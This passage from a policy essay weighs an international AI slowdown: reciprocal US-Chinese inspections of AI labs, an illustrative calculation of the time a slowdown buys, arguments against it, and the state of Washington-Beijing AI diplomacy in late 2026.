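Choussat and Khoja reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that human inspectors could do the job with existing methods. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to the companies' messages, code, work records and computing logs. Many companies already record most of this for their own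 use. AI systems could search the records for suspicious activity, which the auditors could then examine more closely.

This would let governments enforce more detailed rules than a compute threshold. The rules could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or allow further training for safety but not for greater ability. Inspectors could start with a company's largest computing jobs and check whether they are meant to improve its models. To find hidden projects, inspectors would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing power that companies declare, and then check satellite images and electricity use.

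The plan would expose a lot of confidential information. Choussat and Khoja argue that the companies would lose little, because states can already steal their secrets by spying or hacking. American officials seem unlikely to accept this. They have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and in 2001 they helped block biological weapons inspections over a similar worry about exposing secrets.

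Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but START I, one of the treaties behind them, took nine years to negotiate. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that their proposal still depends on political will, though it could spare governments a wait for new technology.

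### How much time a slowdown would buy

A simple calculation shows why the starting date matters. Suppose a regulator takes four years to build, and the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every six months at full pace or every year at half pace. These numbers are illustrative.

| Pace during the four years | Equivalent progress at full pace | Doublings | Growth in task complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
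| Full pace throughout | 4 years | 8 | 256 times |
| Half pace from the start | 2 years | 4 | 16 times |
| Half pace after a one-year delay | 2.5 years | 5 | 32 times |
| Half pace after a two-year delay | 3 years | 6 | 64 times |

Halving the pace from the start would help as much as building the regulator in two years. The second year's capabilities would arrive in the fourth, a delay at the upper end of what Amodei hopes for. Each year that governments or companies wait before slowing down adds half a year of full-pace progress, which in this example doubles the final growth. If they took all four years to agree, the slowdown would not change what the new regulator faced.

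A slowdown would also help compute thresholds last longer. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold would be 1,296 times too high after four years. At half the pace, those four years would bring only two years' worth of progress, and the threshold would be 36 times too high. But this benefit depends on slowing research on algorithms, which is much harder to police than the size of training runs.

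The calculation is less reassuring because AI's real pace is not constant. If AI is now advancing about twice as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, halving the pace would only return it to the earlier rate, at which people already thought governance was too slow.

Governments might also waste the extra time. Guest expects alarmed governments to negotiate faster, but a successful slowdown would probably lead to fewer alarming incidents, so officials might feel less urgency. In this example, halving the pace of AI progress would still help unless it caused the regulator to take eight years to build. Eight years is the top of Guest's range for the negotiations alone, so this is possible, but governments would have to be very slow.

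### The case against slowing down

The most direct drawback of slowing AI is the loss of its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a very large number of people could die because of a two-year slowdown. He accepts a delay because he thinks a disaster would be worse. Someone who considers a disaster very unlikely could accept all his other premises and still reject the slowdown.

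Exceptions for medical AI would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, because better general-purpose models also help with medical research. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations adopt AI slowly anyway, a general slowdown would do little to protect people from many everyday uses and would delay some of the benefits.

A slowdown also gives an advantage to anyone who does not comply. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. This may well be necessary for the first two steps of his plan, but it makes the third harder, because China would have to accept limits on its companies while the United States tried to keep them behind.

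Many people also suspect the companies of acting out of self-interest. Anthropic has filed draft documents for a possible public share sale, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that people commonly read Amodei's essay as marketing for it. Rules written with the help of Anthropic and OpenAI could protect them from competition, particularly if every new company had to pay for auditors and embedded evaluators. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting developers well behind the frontier. A limit on the most capable models, unlike these rules, would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up.

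Enforcement would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states could abuse a system that tracks chips and monitors researchers. They believe the present course is riskier because a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence. But someone who expects superintelligence to arrive late, or never, has much less reason to accept that surveillance.

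### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said AI would be a big topic but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the signing of the White House accord, he described AI as a contest with one winner and probably no second place. He says he is considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he still supports rapid development and more data centres.

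China's position is less clear than Trump suggested. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but his reported remarks did not address the speed of AI development. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account of the summit.

Alberto reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and keep it out of global governance. Yet China's ambassador had asked the UN Security Council for stronger AI regulation that same month. The Chinese government seems to want international rules, but not ones that would preserve America's lead. It might find an equal limit that both countries could verify more acceptable than Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls, but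 the United States would have to give up more.

In September, the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. Its announced purpose does not include negotiating limits on how fast either country develops AI. The next session was due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but the main reported result on AI there was the agreement on military decisions. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
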